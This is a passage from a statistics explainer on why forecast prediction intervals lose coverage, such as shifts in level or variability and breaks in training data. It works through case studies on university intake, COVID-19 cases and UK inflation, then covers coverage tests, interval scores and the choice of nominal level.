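|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 68% | 67% |
| Outcomes above the interval | 32% | 16% |
| Outcomes below the interval | 0.03% | 16% |
| Average distance of a miss beyond the limit | 6.5 MWh | 10.6 MWh |
| Change needed for 95% coverage | Move the centre up by 15 | Double the length |

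After a rise in level, the daily errors add up, and over 30 days the utility would be short by about 30 × 15 = 450 megawatt-hours. If the standard deviation doubles instead, independent daily errors mostly cancel, and the 30-day total has a standard deviation of √30 × 20 = 110 megawatt-hours, but a single bad day is likely to be worse than after a rise in level. If both changes happen together, coverage falls to Φ(0.23) − Φ(−1.73) = 55%.

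The effect of a changed coefficient depends on the input, so the same change can look like a rise in level during a hot month and like extra variability over a whole year. Suppose each degree now moves demand by 23 megawatt-hours instead of 20, while demand on an average 20-degree day stays the same. On a 25-degree day the forecast is 5 × 3 = 15 megawatt-hours too low, and coverage is 68%, as if the level had risen by 15. On a 15-degree day the forecast is 15 too high. Over a year in which temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the errors centre on zero with a variance of 10² + 15² = 325, and coverage is 72%.

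### The case against shifts in level

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that unexpected shifts in level are the main source of systematic forecast failure. In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, they base their theory on an economy that shifts at unanticipated times, data that are inaccurate, and models that are wrong in unknown ways. The Economics Observatory defines a location shift as an unexpected change in the average value of the data, and forecast failure as outcomes far from the forecasts, measured in standard errors.

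They argue partly by elimination. A wrong model or a missing input usually makes the residuals larger, so the intervals allow for it. Errors in estimated parameters shrink as the data accumulate. A shift in level pushes every forecast in the same direction, which none of these other problems normally does. Hendry (2000) classified forecast errors without reference to any particular model and concluded that such shifts are a major cause of systematic failure, while other sources seem to pose fewer problems.

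The failure can also continue long after the shift, because many models forecast a return to the average they learned. Suppose a series follows

yₜ − μ = ρ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

where μ is its long-run average and ρ is between 0 and 1. If the average rises by δ and the series settles around its new level, the old model still pulls its forecasts towards μ. Its average error h steps ahead is

(1 − ρʰ) × δ

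With ρ = 0.5, noise of standard deviation 1 and a rise of 3, the forecasts are 1.5 too low one step ahead, and coverage is 68%. Four steps ahead they are 2.8 too low, while the model's standard deviation has grown only to 1.15, and coverage is 32%. The bias and coverage stay the same every period until someone changes the model. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) therefore concentrates on ways to limit these runs of errors.

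Hendry and Mizon's simulation qualifies the original argument. A change in a series' dependence on its own past caused forecast failure there, but only when the series had a non-zero mean. In the model yₜ = c + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, the long-run average is c/(1 − ρ). With c = 5, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the average from 10 to 12.5. Once the series has settled there, one-step forecasts made with the old ρ are 1.25 standard deviations too low on average, and coverage is 76%. With c = 0, the average stays at zero, and the same change in ρ leaves coverage at 94.8%. Most of the lost coverage comes from the shift in the average, so this example extends the original argument more than it contradicts it.

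The Economics Observatory points out that forecasts can also fail systematically when growth gradually departs from its past rate, and gives productivity as an example. If growth falls from 2% to 0.5% a year, a forecast that still assumes 2% will put the level about 1.5% too high after one year and about 7.5% too high after five.

The argument is about systematic errors, but intervals can cover too little without them. Doubling the standard deviation reduced coverage as much as the shift in level did, even though the errors still centred on zero. Someone who cares mainly about coverage therefore has as much reason to worry about changes in variability as about changes in level.

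Evidence from very long records suggests that models with constant parameters can still do reasonably well on average. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested six simple models on 136 annual series, such as inflation, interest rates and GDP growth in up to 18 countries. Each series covered roughly 150 years, including two world wars and the Great Depression. The models forecast each series' average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years, with nominal 68% intervals.

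For variables that tend to return to an average, a first-order autoregression (the model with ρ above) had half of its coverage rates between 61% and 80% at 10 years, and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. For more persistent variables such as interest rates, a random walk's intervals typically covered 58% to 77% of outcomes at 10 years. No model was well calibrated at 50 years.

The spread at 10 years is about what chance would produce. A century of test data contains only ten separate decades, and with ten independent forecasts, half of a perfect method's coverage rates would fall between roughly 58% and 78%. But with so few decades, the test could easily miss moderate undercoverage in any one series.

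Lunsford and West's results are compatible with Clements and Hendry's, and were not a reply to them. A 95% interval whose coverage drops to 68% in one year out of ten still averages 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 68% ≈ 92% coverage. The models also had at least 48 years of data to learn from, and the shifts in those years increased their estimated variances.

### Breaks inside the training data

A break before fitting can make prediction intervals too wide. The jump enters the training data as one very large error, and the fitted model then allows for more errors of that size.

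A series of 24 observations has noise of standard deviation 1 around a level that jumps once, by 10. A random-walk model bases the width of its prediction intervals on s, the estimated standard deviation of the 23 changes between neighbouring values. Noise alone gives these changes a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The jump adds about 10²/23 = 4.3, which raises s from √2 = 1.4 to √6.3 = 2.5. If the level doesn't jump again, the one-step errors still have a standard deviation of 1.4, so a nominal 80% interval covers 98% of outcomes.

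With 200 observations, the jump adds only 0.5 to the variance. The intervals can still be too wide at longer horizons, because a random-walk model assumes that errors grow with the horizon, while the true level stays constant. Four steps ahead, the 80% interval covers 99.6% of outcomes. Without the jump, an automatic method would probably have treated the series as nearly constant and kept its intervals narrow.

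Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, found this overcoverage in a simulation. They compared standard methods, such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google released in August 2026. Google trained it on a huge collection of series, and it can forecast new ones without further training. In one of the nine simulated processes, a slowly wandering level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the training data. The researchers generated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, and forecast the next 12 values.

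After the break, the classical methods' nominal 80% intervals covered between 96.6% and 99.9% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83% to 89% and were about half as long. It also had the best interval score, a penalty that combines length and misses, at every series length. Its advantage came mostly from the shorter intervals, since the best classical method's point forecasts were within about 6% of its own in accuracy. Ebrahim and colleagues attribute the classical result to the inflated variance, but they can't explain how TimesFM-3 avoided the problem, because nobody can tell from its 330 million parameters how it computes its forecasts. Intervals from two other pretrained models, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-Bolt, covered 91% and 92% on the same process, so pretraining alone does not guarantee the right length.

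The simulation's break is in the training data by design, because no method could have forecast one in the test period. The simulation therefore measures how well methods recover from a regime change that has already happened, but does not measure how they would cope with the next one.

A model that does not adapt to the new level can cover too little even when the jump has greatly increased its estimated variance. Suppose a forecaster fits a constant average to a long series with the same jump of 10, again 70% of the way through. The fitted average is 3 above the old level and 7 below the new one, and s is √(1 + 10² × 0.7 × 0.3) = 4.7. The 95% interval extends 9.2 either side and covers 98.6% of new outcomes, but the 80% interval extends only 6.0 and covers 16%. An analyst who checked only the 95% intervals would see high coverage even though the forecast was 7 noise standard deviations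 too low.

### University intake in Vietnam, 2025

Intervals whose length depends on recent data can become shorter just before errors grow. Mai and Kang (2026) report a clear case in *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*. They forecast how many students each Vietnamese degree programme would enrol, using its published quota (the number of places on offer) and other public information. They tuned the method on 5,385 programmes in 2024 and applied it unchanged to 2025.

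In 2025 the government abolished separate early-admission rounds and placed all applicants in a single round. It was also the first year of a reformed school-leaving exam. In 2024, 62.8% of programmes reported an intake exactly equal to their quota. In 2025, only 10.4% did among the 2,179 programmes in the main interval test, which excluded those whose quotas had more than doubled or halved.

Mai and Kang built their nominal 90% intervals in two steps. A regression predicted how large each programme's error would be. They then multiplied this prediction by a constant, chosen so that the intervals would cover enough programmes at universities held back for calibration. The regression used the programme's size, the disagreement between six models, and the gap between the previous year's intake and quota. That last input caused the trouble:

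| | Forecasts for 2024 | Forecasts for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes that exactly filled their quota the year before | 38.7% | 62.8% |
| Average gap between intake and quota the year before | 16.5% | 6.5% |
| Average predicted error scale | 5.27 | 4.25 |
| Average interval length (students) | 65.6 | 51.2 |
| Average absolute error (students) | 11.3 | 18.5 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 89.3% | 74.6% |

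For the 2025 forecasts, the regression took its inputs from 2024, when most programmes had hit their quotas exactly. Programmes with small gaps from their quotas had been easier to forecast in the past, so the regression predicted small errors. The intervals became 22% shorter, while the average error rose by 63%.

Coverage fell because the relationship between the previous year's gap and the size of the error had changed. The inputs had also shifted, but that alone would not have lowered coverage. If programmes that filled their quotas in 2024 had still been easy to forecast in 2025, shorter intervals would have been correct.

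Constant-length intervals, which could not shrink, covered 83.3% in 2025. This suggests that shrinkage explains part of the shortfall and larger errors explain the rest. The constant-length intervals covered 92.0% of the smallest fifth of programmes but only 65.8% of the largest fifth, compared with 76.4% of the largest fifth for the variable-length intervals.

The change looks more like extra variability than a shift in level. The share of programmes that exceeded their quota by more than 5% rose from 2.1% to over 20%, but eight of the ten programmes furthest from their quotas were under quota. A pharmacy programme at one private university enrolled 28 students for 300 places, and a Chinese language programme at another enrolled 1,578 for 899.

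The new rules may not be the only cause of the low coverage. The number of universities reporting that every programme was exactly full jumped from 10 in 2023 to 68 in 2024, then fell to 3 in 2025. Some of them had probably reported their quotas as their actual intake. If so, the apparent stability of 2024 was partly a data error, and the regression was fitted to data that were wrong as well as outdated. Mai and Kang say that only ministry audit data could separate the effect of these errors from that of the new rules. National coverage could also be different, because 141 of the 298 universities had not disclosed their 2025 intake, and these were more often private.

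### COVID-19 cases in the United States, 2020–2021

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and government bodies, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a combined forecast, called an ensemble. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of reported cases, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021.

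Coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week intervals covered less than half of the outcomes for states and territories. The worst results came early in the Omicron wave. In the last set of case forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

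Here, the growth rate changed. Suppose cases have been steady, and a forecaster's errors on a logarithmic scale have a standard deviation of 0.15 one week ahead and 0.30 four weeks ahead. Cases then start to grow by 30% a week, or 0.26 a week on that scale. One week ahead, the forecast is 0.26/0.15 = 1.75 standard deviations too low, and coverage is 58%. Four weeks ahead, the error is four times as large but the interval is only twice as long, so the forecast is 3.5 standard deviations too low and coverage is 6%. Lopez and colleagues also found that coverage was worse at four weeks than at one.

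Coverage was already below 50% in the winter of 2020, before the Delta wave, so it can fall this low without a new variant. The forecasts were also too high in January 2021, when cases fell much faster than the ensemble had predicted. Only three of the 26 models assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period, and the rest made no allowance for such a change.

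Regime changes explain the timing of the worst failures better than the low coverage over the full period. Over that period, only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at national, state and county level, and the lowest coverage was 23%. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36%. Many intervals were probably too narrow even in quieter months, because residuals ordinarily understate future errors.

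The Hub's forecasts of deaths had a better record, and Lopez and colleagues describe the ensemble for deaths as consistently accurate in their earlier evaluations. Deaths usually occur some weeks after infection, and cases are reported sooner, so forecasters could use case counts to anticipate part of a coming rise in deaths. They had no equally good early signal for cases.

### British inflation, 2021–2022

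In 2021, the Bank of England published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, whose shaded area was meant to contain 90% of outcomes. Consumer price inflation reached 11.1% in 2022, according to the Economics Observatory, against a target of 2%. That rate was far above the shaded areas in the 2021 forecasts. *Learning from forecast errors*, a technical paper from the Bank (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), accepts that the Bank's central forecasts badly underestimated the size and persistence of the rise.

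A coverage rate over such a short period would mean little. The Bank makes a new forecast every quarter, each reaching several years ahead, so the same surge in inflation can cause a dozen misses that together are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

Part of the failure came from one input, energy prices. Bank staff estimate that energy price rises linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain roughly half of the error in forecasts made in late 2021. Even if forecasters had known energy prices in advance, inflation might still have fallen outside the intervals. For example, if inflation ended up four forecast standard deviations above the centre, removing half of that error would leave it two above, still outside a 90% interval, which extends only 1.645 standard deviations from the centre.

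The other half is harder to explain. Abiry and colleagues cite research by two Bank economists, Kanngiesser and Willems, which suggests that the forecasts may have underestimated how strongly wages and unemployment affect inflation. If so, the models' coefficients were too small, but this would count as a regime change only if the true effects had grown after the Bank fitted its models. The coefficients may have been too small from the start.

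In an outside review that the Bank of England (2024) commissioned and published, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke found that other central banks and private forecasters had become less accurate to a similar degree. Abiry and colleagues conclude that the cause was generally a more volatile economy rather than a particular fault in the Bank's methods. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) adds that the Bank's forecasts over the past decade were at least as accurate as the average outside forecaster's.

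These comparisons are reassuring about the Bank's relative skill, but they don't test its intervals. An unexpected shift in average inflation would increase every forecaster's errors, and so would a more volatile economy. Several forecasts in a row were too low, which could reflect a shift in the average or, because the forecasts overlapped, a single very large shock.

Intervals based on past errors are especially vulnerable to a regime change. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, use past errors to build intervals for GDP growth in Germany and the United States. They assume that the distribution of errors at each horizon stays constant over time, partly because they have too few past errors to estimate anything more complex. For a German forecast made in mid-September, their 80% interval extends about 0.35 percentage points either side for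 the current year and 2 points for the next.

Coverage in the tests was close to the nominal level. However, the tests used cross-validation, which usually lets errors from later years help set the intervals for earlier ones, whereas a forecaster in 2021 could not have used errors from 2022.

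## Measuring coverage and length together

A utility that issues a hundred 95% intervals should expect about five misses, but it could easily get two or eight even if the intervals are correct. Before looking for a missing input or a regime change, it needs to check whether a shortfall in coverage is larger than chance would produce. It also needs to judge coverage together with interval length.

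### How much coverage varies by chance

If n forecasts are independent and each has a 95% chance of covering the outcome, the measured coverage has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/n). This is 2.2 percentage points for 100 forecasts, 1.4 for 250 and 0.7 for 1,000. Coverage of 92% over 100 forecasts is weak evidence of a problem, because correct 95% intervals miss eight or more outcomes in 100 about 13% of the time.

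The usual formal test comes from bank regulation. Banks estimate their value-at-risk, a loss that they should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. Regulators need to check whether larger losses happen more often than that. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that works equally well for prediction intervals. Suppose x of n outcomes fall outside their intervals, so that the observed miss rate is p = x/n, and the nominal miss rate is α. The statistic is

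2 × [(n − x) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − α)) + x × ln(p/α)]

The likelihood-ratio statistic compares how likely the record of hits and misses would be if the true miss rate were the observed rate, p, with how likely it would be if the true rate were the intended rate, α. The statistic is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. When the intervals are correct and there are many forecasts, it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so forecasters usually treat a larger value as evidence that the coverage is wrong.

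Here is the test for the same 10% miss rate at two sample sizes, with α = 0.05:

- **4 misses in 40:** 2 × [36 × ln(0.90/0.95) + 4 × ln(0.10/0.05)] = 2 × (−1.946 + 2.773) = 1.7
- **25 misses in 250:** 2 × [225 × ln(0.90/0.95) + 25 × ln(0.10/0.05)] = 2 × (−12.17 + 17.33) = 10.3

Only the second is significant. At a constant 10% miss rate, the statistic grows in proportion to n and passes 3.84 at about 93 forecasts.

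A value below 3.84 doesn't show that the intervals cover 95% of outcomes, because the test often misses undercoverage in short records. If the true miss rate is 10%, 40 forecasts have about a 21% chance of producing enough misses to reach significance, while 250 have about an 88% chance. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) cites similar figures from Kupiec for a bank whose losses exceed the stated level on 3% of days instead of 1%. The test has a 65% chance of detecting this with one year of daily data and about a 90% chance with two.

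The 3.84 threshold is also unreliable for short records. With no misses in 40 forecasts, the statistic is 4.1 (counting 0 × ln 0 as zero), yet correct intervals produce such a record 13% of the time. Including the cases with too many misses, the false-alarm rate is 14% instead of 5%. Wallis (2001) recast the test in the more familiar chi-squared form and considered its exact distribution in small samples. The chi-squared statistic is

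(x − nα)²/[nα(1 − α)]

This version is the better choice for a record as short as 40 forecasts. At the same threshold, it has a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a 37% chance of detecting a true miss rate of 10%.

### Runs of misses

A count of misses doesn't show when they happened. Under rules that took effect in 1998, American regulators sorted banks by how often their losses had exceeded their 1% value-at-risk in the last 250 trading days. Four times or fewer put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone, where it had to hold the most capital. Campbell argues that four misses in a row, which would have left a bank in the green zone, can be a worse sign than eight misses spread evenly.

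Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only average coverage, even when the spread of the errors clearly changed over time. His test checks whether a miss is more likely straight after another miss. As an illustration, suppose a utility has 13 misses in 250 days, and five of them came the day after another miss. The 249 pairs of consecutive days divide as follows:

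| | Covered today | Missed today | Miss rate today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered yesterday | 228 | 8 | 3.4% |
| Missed yesterday | 8 | 5 | 38% |

If misses were independent, the miss rate should be about the same after a miss as after a covered outcome. In this record it is 38% after a miss and 3.4% after a covered outcome. The log-likelihood is −43.6 with these separate rates and −51.0 with a single rate of 5.2%. Twice the difference is 14.9, far above the 3.84 threshold for rejecting independence. Kupiec's statistic, which tests only the overall miss rate, is 0.02 because 13 misses in 250 is close to 5%. Missing inputs that change slowly can cause misses to cluster in this way.

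A forecaster can test both properties at once by adding the two statistics and comparing the sum with a threshold of 5.99. The joint test can still miss serious faults. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 250 daily returns whose variance changed from day to day, and used them to test several wrong models. One model assumed a constant variance equal to the true average. Kupiec's test rejected it in 21% of simulations and the joint test in 25%. For estimates based on the sorted returns of the previous 500 days, the rejection rates were 23% and 33%.

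These were 1% limits, which a correct model would breach only two or three times in 250 days. A 95% interval should have about 12 misses over the same period, which gives the tests more data. Christoffersen's test also uses only consecutive forecasts, so it can fail to detect misses that cluster within a month without being adjacent. Campbell describes a later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier that uses the time between misses instead.

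### Overlapping horizons and related series

Good intervals can also produce runs of misses if the forecasts overlap. A forecast made in January for the following January and one made in February for the following February share 11 months of unexpected events, so they tend to miss together, as the Bank of England's inflation forecasts did. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) notes that even with optimal forecasts, misses can be related when their dates are less than one forecast horizon apart. Christoffersen's test would then give false alarms.

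Overlap between forecast periods also makes estimates of coverage less precise. Suppose a forecaster makes 120 monthly forecasts, each 12 months ahead, and each error is the sum of 12 independent monthly shocks of equal size. These 120 forecasts provide only about as much information about coverage as 22 independent ones. The standard error of measured coverage is about 4.6 percentage points instead of 2.0, so a measured coverage of 90% would not be surprising even if true coverage were 95%. Testing only every twelfth forecast avoids the overlap but leaves ten forecasts, too few to detect anything except a large shortfall.

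The same loss of information occurs when many series share a cause. A heatwave can push demand above the interval in every town at once. Granger (1996), in *Can We Improve the Perceived Quality of Economic Forecasts?*, observed that economic forecasters use many different techniques but are all occasionally wrong in the same direction. If a retailer issues sales intervals for m shops each day, and the misses at any two shops have a correlation of r, one day's forecasts are worth

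m/[1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent ones. With 50 shops and a correlation of 0.2, this is 50/10.8 = 4.6. After 20 independent days the retailer has 1,000 forecasts, but they are worth only about 93, and the standard error of coverage is 2.3 points instead of 0.7. The 9.7 million forecasts in the COVID-19 evaluation had the same limitation, since they all came from 18 months of one epidemic.

### The interval score

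An interval from minus infinity to infinity covers every outcome but is useless. A forecaster could pass both coverage tests by issuing such intervals on a randomly chosen 95% of days and extremely narrow ones on the other 5%. But shorter intervals aren't always better. Chatfield describes two models that fitted the same series plausibly. One produced much wider intervals, which were more realistic because the series later rose sharply.

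The interval score combines length and misses in one number. It goes back to a 1972 paper by the statistician Robert Winkler. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, the score is

- u − l, if y is inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y), if y is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u), if y is above it

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance beyond a limit adds 40 to the score. If the utility's interval runs from 480 to 520 megawatt-hours and demand is 510, the score is the interval's width, 40. If demand is 530, which is 10 above the upper limit, the score is 40 + 40 × 10 = 440.

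The factor of 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report the limits they believe in. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper limit by a small amount d. This adds d to the length on every forecast, and reduces the penalty by 40 × d whenever the outcome is above the limit. The change is worthwhile if the probability of an outcome above the limit is more than 1/40, or 2.5%. Once the probability is below 2.5%, lowering the limit is better. In symbols, the derivative of the expected score with respect to u is

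1 − (2/α) × P(y > u)

This equals zero when P(y > u) = α/2. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

For example, suppose forecast errors are normal, centred on zero, with a true standard deviation of 2. An interval with half-length h has an expected score of

2h + 80 × [2 × φ(h/2) − h × (1 − Φ(h/2))]

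where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The expression in square brackets is the average distance above the upper limit, counting covered outcomes as zero. The 80 is 40 for each side.

| Half-length | Coverage | Length | Average penalty for misses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 67% | 3.9 | 13.8 | 17.8 |
| 3.14 | 88% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| 3.92 (correct) | 95% | 7.8 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
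| 4.90 | 98.6% | 9.8 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| 8.00 | 99.99% | 16.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |

The first row shows the interval of a forecaster who thinks the standard deviation is 1. It scores slightly worse than an interval four times as long that almost always contains the outcome. Moderate errors in length worsen the score much less, and an interval 20% too short scores about the same as one 25% too long.

Because a poor score can come from intervals that are too short or too long, forecasters should report coverage and average length with it. Coverage tests can also detect some faults sooner. With the half-length of 3.14, Kupiec's statistic would typically pass 3.84, its 5% critical value, after about 55 independent forecasts. A comparison of scores would take about 270 forecasts to reach the same significance level, because the difference in score between this interval and the correct one is only 0.9 on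 average and varies greatly from forecast to forecast.

Modern Forecasting's *How confident are you?* describes a simulation in which coverage and the interval score gave opposite rankings. The simulation used four models to forecast the last 24 months of 1,000 seasonal monthly series, each 120 months long. Lengths and scores in the table are relative to the third model.

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative length | Relative interval score |
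|---|---|---|---|
| No seasonal pattern | 95.8% | 2.25 | 2.09 |
| Seasonal pattern and an unnecessary trend | 91.0% | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Correct form, estimated parameters | 93.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct form, true parameters | 95.1% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Among the three models with estimated parameters, the one without seasonality had the coverage closest to 95% but by far the worst interval score. Its intervals widened to allow for the missing seasonal pattern, as they do for any other omitted input. This explains the good coverage, which the post calls difficult to explain. Modern Forecasting used relative scores because the interval score is in the units of the outcome, so a plain average over many series would mostly reflect those with the largest values.

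Comparisons based on the interval score also remain valid for counts, whereas coverage tests can reject a perfect forecast when the counts are small. Suppose weekly sales of a spare part follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of 2. The correct 95% interval is 0 to 5, but it covers 98.3% of outcomes, because an upper limit of 4 would leave more than 2.5% above it. With a typical record of 4 misses in 250 weeks, Kupiec's statistic is 8.2, so the shop would reject the forecast. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) point out this problem in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*. They add that testing only for coverage that is too low would not solve it, because such a test could not detect intervals that are too long.

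### Whether coverage should come first

Many forecasters use a simpler rule than the interval score. They discard any method whose coverage is below the nominal level, then choose the remaining method with the shortest intervals. Askanazi and colleagues show that this rule follows from giving undercoverage an infinite penalty, which they consider unreasonably harsh. The rule would reject a method with 94.9% coverage in favor of one with 95% coverage and intervals ten times as long. If every method covers too little, the rule cannot rank them, and undercoverage is common in real records.

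The rule is even harsher with limited data. Over 100 forecasts, a strict 95% cutoff would discard a method with exactly 95% coverage 38% of the time, because that is how often it would have six or more misses. Discarding only methods whose shortfall is statistically significant makes this less likely, but then a bad method can pass because it has too few forecasts.

Choosing the method with the shortest intervals can lead to the wrong choice, even when average coverage is exactly right. Suppose calm and stormy days are equally common, and errors have a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 4 on stormy days. The table compares intervals that cover 95% on each kind of day with the shortest intervals, on average, that cover 95% overall.

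| | Correct on each kind of day | Shortest on average |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on calm days | 95% | 98.4% |
| Coverage on stormy days | 95% | 91.6% |
| Average length | 9.80 | 9.32 |
| Average interval score | 11.7 | 12.1 |

The second method produces shorter intervals by covering less on stormy days, when each extra point of coverage requires a larger increase in length. It would rank first under the coverage-first rule, but the first method has the better interval score.

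Simple loss functions that trade coverage directly against length can favour a zero-length interval over the correct one. Suppose the loss is 0.1 times the interval's length, minus 1 if the interval covers the outcome. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, the correct 95% interval has an expected loss of 0.784 − 0.95 = −0.17. This is better than the loss of 0 for a zero-length interval, which never covers the outcome. With a standard deviation of 3, the correct interval's expected loss rises to 1.176 − 0.95 = 0.23, so the zero-length interval has the lower loss. A forecaster is therefore rewarded for claiming complete certainty when the outcome becomes harder to predict. Askanazi and colleagues call this the Casella paradox, after the statistician George Casella.

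Askanazi and colleagues also consider adding a limited penalty for undercoverage to the logarithm of the interval's length. If one percentage point of undercoverage is penalized only as much as a 1% increase in length, forecasters have a reason to cover too little, because going from 95% to 94% coverage makes a normal interval 4% shorter. Askanazi and colleagues suggest a penalty at least five times as large for normal errors. But if the errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the same change makes the interval 7% shorter, so a penalty five times as large would still be too small.

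Askanazi and colleagues object to the interval score because it assumes the forecaster is aiming for particular quantiles. A 95% interval could leave 2.5% of outcomes on each side, or all 5% on one side. When errors are lopsided, the shortest interval is usually not the one with equal tails. In their example, the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and is usually close to zero, and the intervals are meant to cover 75% of outcomes. The shortest correct interval has length 0.13 and covers 75%. A badly placed attempt at the equal-tailed interval has length 0.19 and covers only 70%. The second interval still gets the better (lower) score, 0.26 compared with 0.29, because the outcomes that the shortest interval misses are all above it, some of them far above. A forecaster who was asked only for a short interval with 75% coverage could fairly object to being scored this way.

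They left open whether a better score for the shortest interval exists. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that no such score exists for broad classes of distributions that matter in practice. Whatever score a judge uses, some forecasters could improve their expected score by reporting something other than their true shortest interval. The proof doesn't cover every class, and the question remains open for mixtures of normal distributions. For equal-tailed intervals, the two also showed that the interval score is essentially the only suitable one that treats both sides alike and does not depend on where zero is on the scale.

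Another practical advantage of equal-tailed intervals is that they stay equal-tailed after a change of scale, such as taking logarithms, whereas the shortest interval may not stay the shortest. The two kinds of interval are identical when the error distribution is symmetric with a single peak, so the dispute does not arise in that case. Anyone who commissions forecasts can avoid most of the problem by asking for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles instead of "a 95% interval". When the quantile levels of published intervals are unknown, it is safer to compare coverage, length and the number of misses on each side than to rely on a small difference in score.

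Askanazi and colleagues would prefer forecasters to publish complete probability distributions instead of intervals, since distributions can be compared using established scores. Brehmer and Gneiting agree that distributions are the ideal. But many published forecasts consist only of a central value and a range, and these still have to be evaluated.

### Choosing the nominal level

The nominal level affects how useful an interval is and how easy it is to check. Granger proposed that economists publish 50% intervals instead of 95% ones because, as Chatfield explains, they are less sensitive to outliers and to failures of the model's assumptions. A forecaster has plenty of data for estimating the middle half of a distribution but only a few extreme errors for estimating the outer 5%.

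Whether this works depends on how the forecaster sets the limits. If the limits come from ranked past errors, a few outliers hardly change a 50% interval. The standard formula sets them 0.67 estimated standard deviations either side of the forecast, so outliers widen the interval by increasing that estimate. If errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the standard deviation is correct, the formula's 50% intervals cover 67% of outcomes, while its 95% intervals still cover close to 95%.

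Using a lower nominal level doesn't correct a wrong spread either. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, a 50% interval covers only 26%. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a classic study by Alpert and Raiffa, who asked people to give 50% ranges for unknown quantities. Twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside, so coverage was about 33%. If the errors were normal and the ranges correctly centred, the ranges were only about 64% as long as they should have been. A 95% interval that was too short by the same proportion would cover about 79%. The COVID-19 case forecasts also covered too little at the 50% level.

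Chatfield objects to 50% intervals because a range with only an even chance of containing the outcome seems undesirable. He accepts that 95% intervals can become too wide to be useful once forecasters allow for every source of error, and suggests 90% or 80% intervals as a compromise. His objection is strongest where misses do serious harm. For example, a grid operator who prepared only for demand within a 50% interval would be unprepared on about half of all days.

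Revealing an error in the spread usually takes more data with 50% intervals than with 95% intervals, even though 50% intervals miss more often. If the estimated standard deviation is 80% of the true one and the errors are normal, coverage of 50% intervals falls to 41%. The 95% intervals lose fewer percentage points of coverage, but their number of misses more than doubles. Kupiec's statistic would typically pass 3.84 after about 55 independent forecasts with 95% intervals, compared with about 120 with 50% intervals.

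Forecasters can report intervals at several levels. The COVID-19 teams reported many quantiles, and each matching pair, such as 25% and 75% or 2.5% and 97.5%, forms an equal-tailed interval. Brehmer and Gneiting support judging such forecasts by an average of their interval scores. With a complete distribution, a forecaster can use PIT values to check coverage at every level at once. Each PIT value is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the one that occurred.

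## Finding the cause of a shortfall

Suppose the utility's 95% intervals missed demand on 29 of the last 250 days, so coverage was 88%. A significance test would show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the analyst would still have to find the cause. The checks below start with those that need only forecasts and outcomes and end with those that also need the model's inputs.

### Comparing residuals with new errors

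The analyst should first compare three sets of errors: the residuals, the rolling-origin errors from within the training period, and the errors from the forecast period. Suppose their root mean squares are 10, 10.4 and 12.5 megawatt-hours. The first two sets come from the same period, so the increase from 10 to 10.4 is residual optimism, the tendency of residuals to be smaller than errors on new data. This alone would lower coverage only to Φ(19.6/10.4) − Φ(−19.6/10.4) = 94%. Most of the shortfall must come from something that differs between the two periods, such as input quality or customer behaviour.

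This comparison needs a reasonably long record. With n independent normal errors, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 1/√(2n) of its value. That is 4.5% for 250 errors, so the increase from 10.4 to 12.5 is probably real. With 40 errors it is 11%, and the same increase could easily be due to chance.

Without rolling-origin errors, the analyst can use the number of coefficients and observations to estimate how much the residuals understate new errors. For a regression with 10 coefficients and 500 observations, new errors should be about 1.02 times as large as the residuals, far less than 12.5/10 = 1.25. But this estimate ignores any models the analyst tried and dropped.

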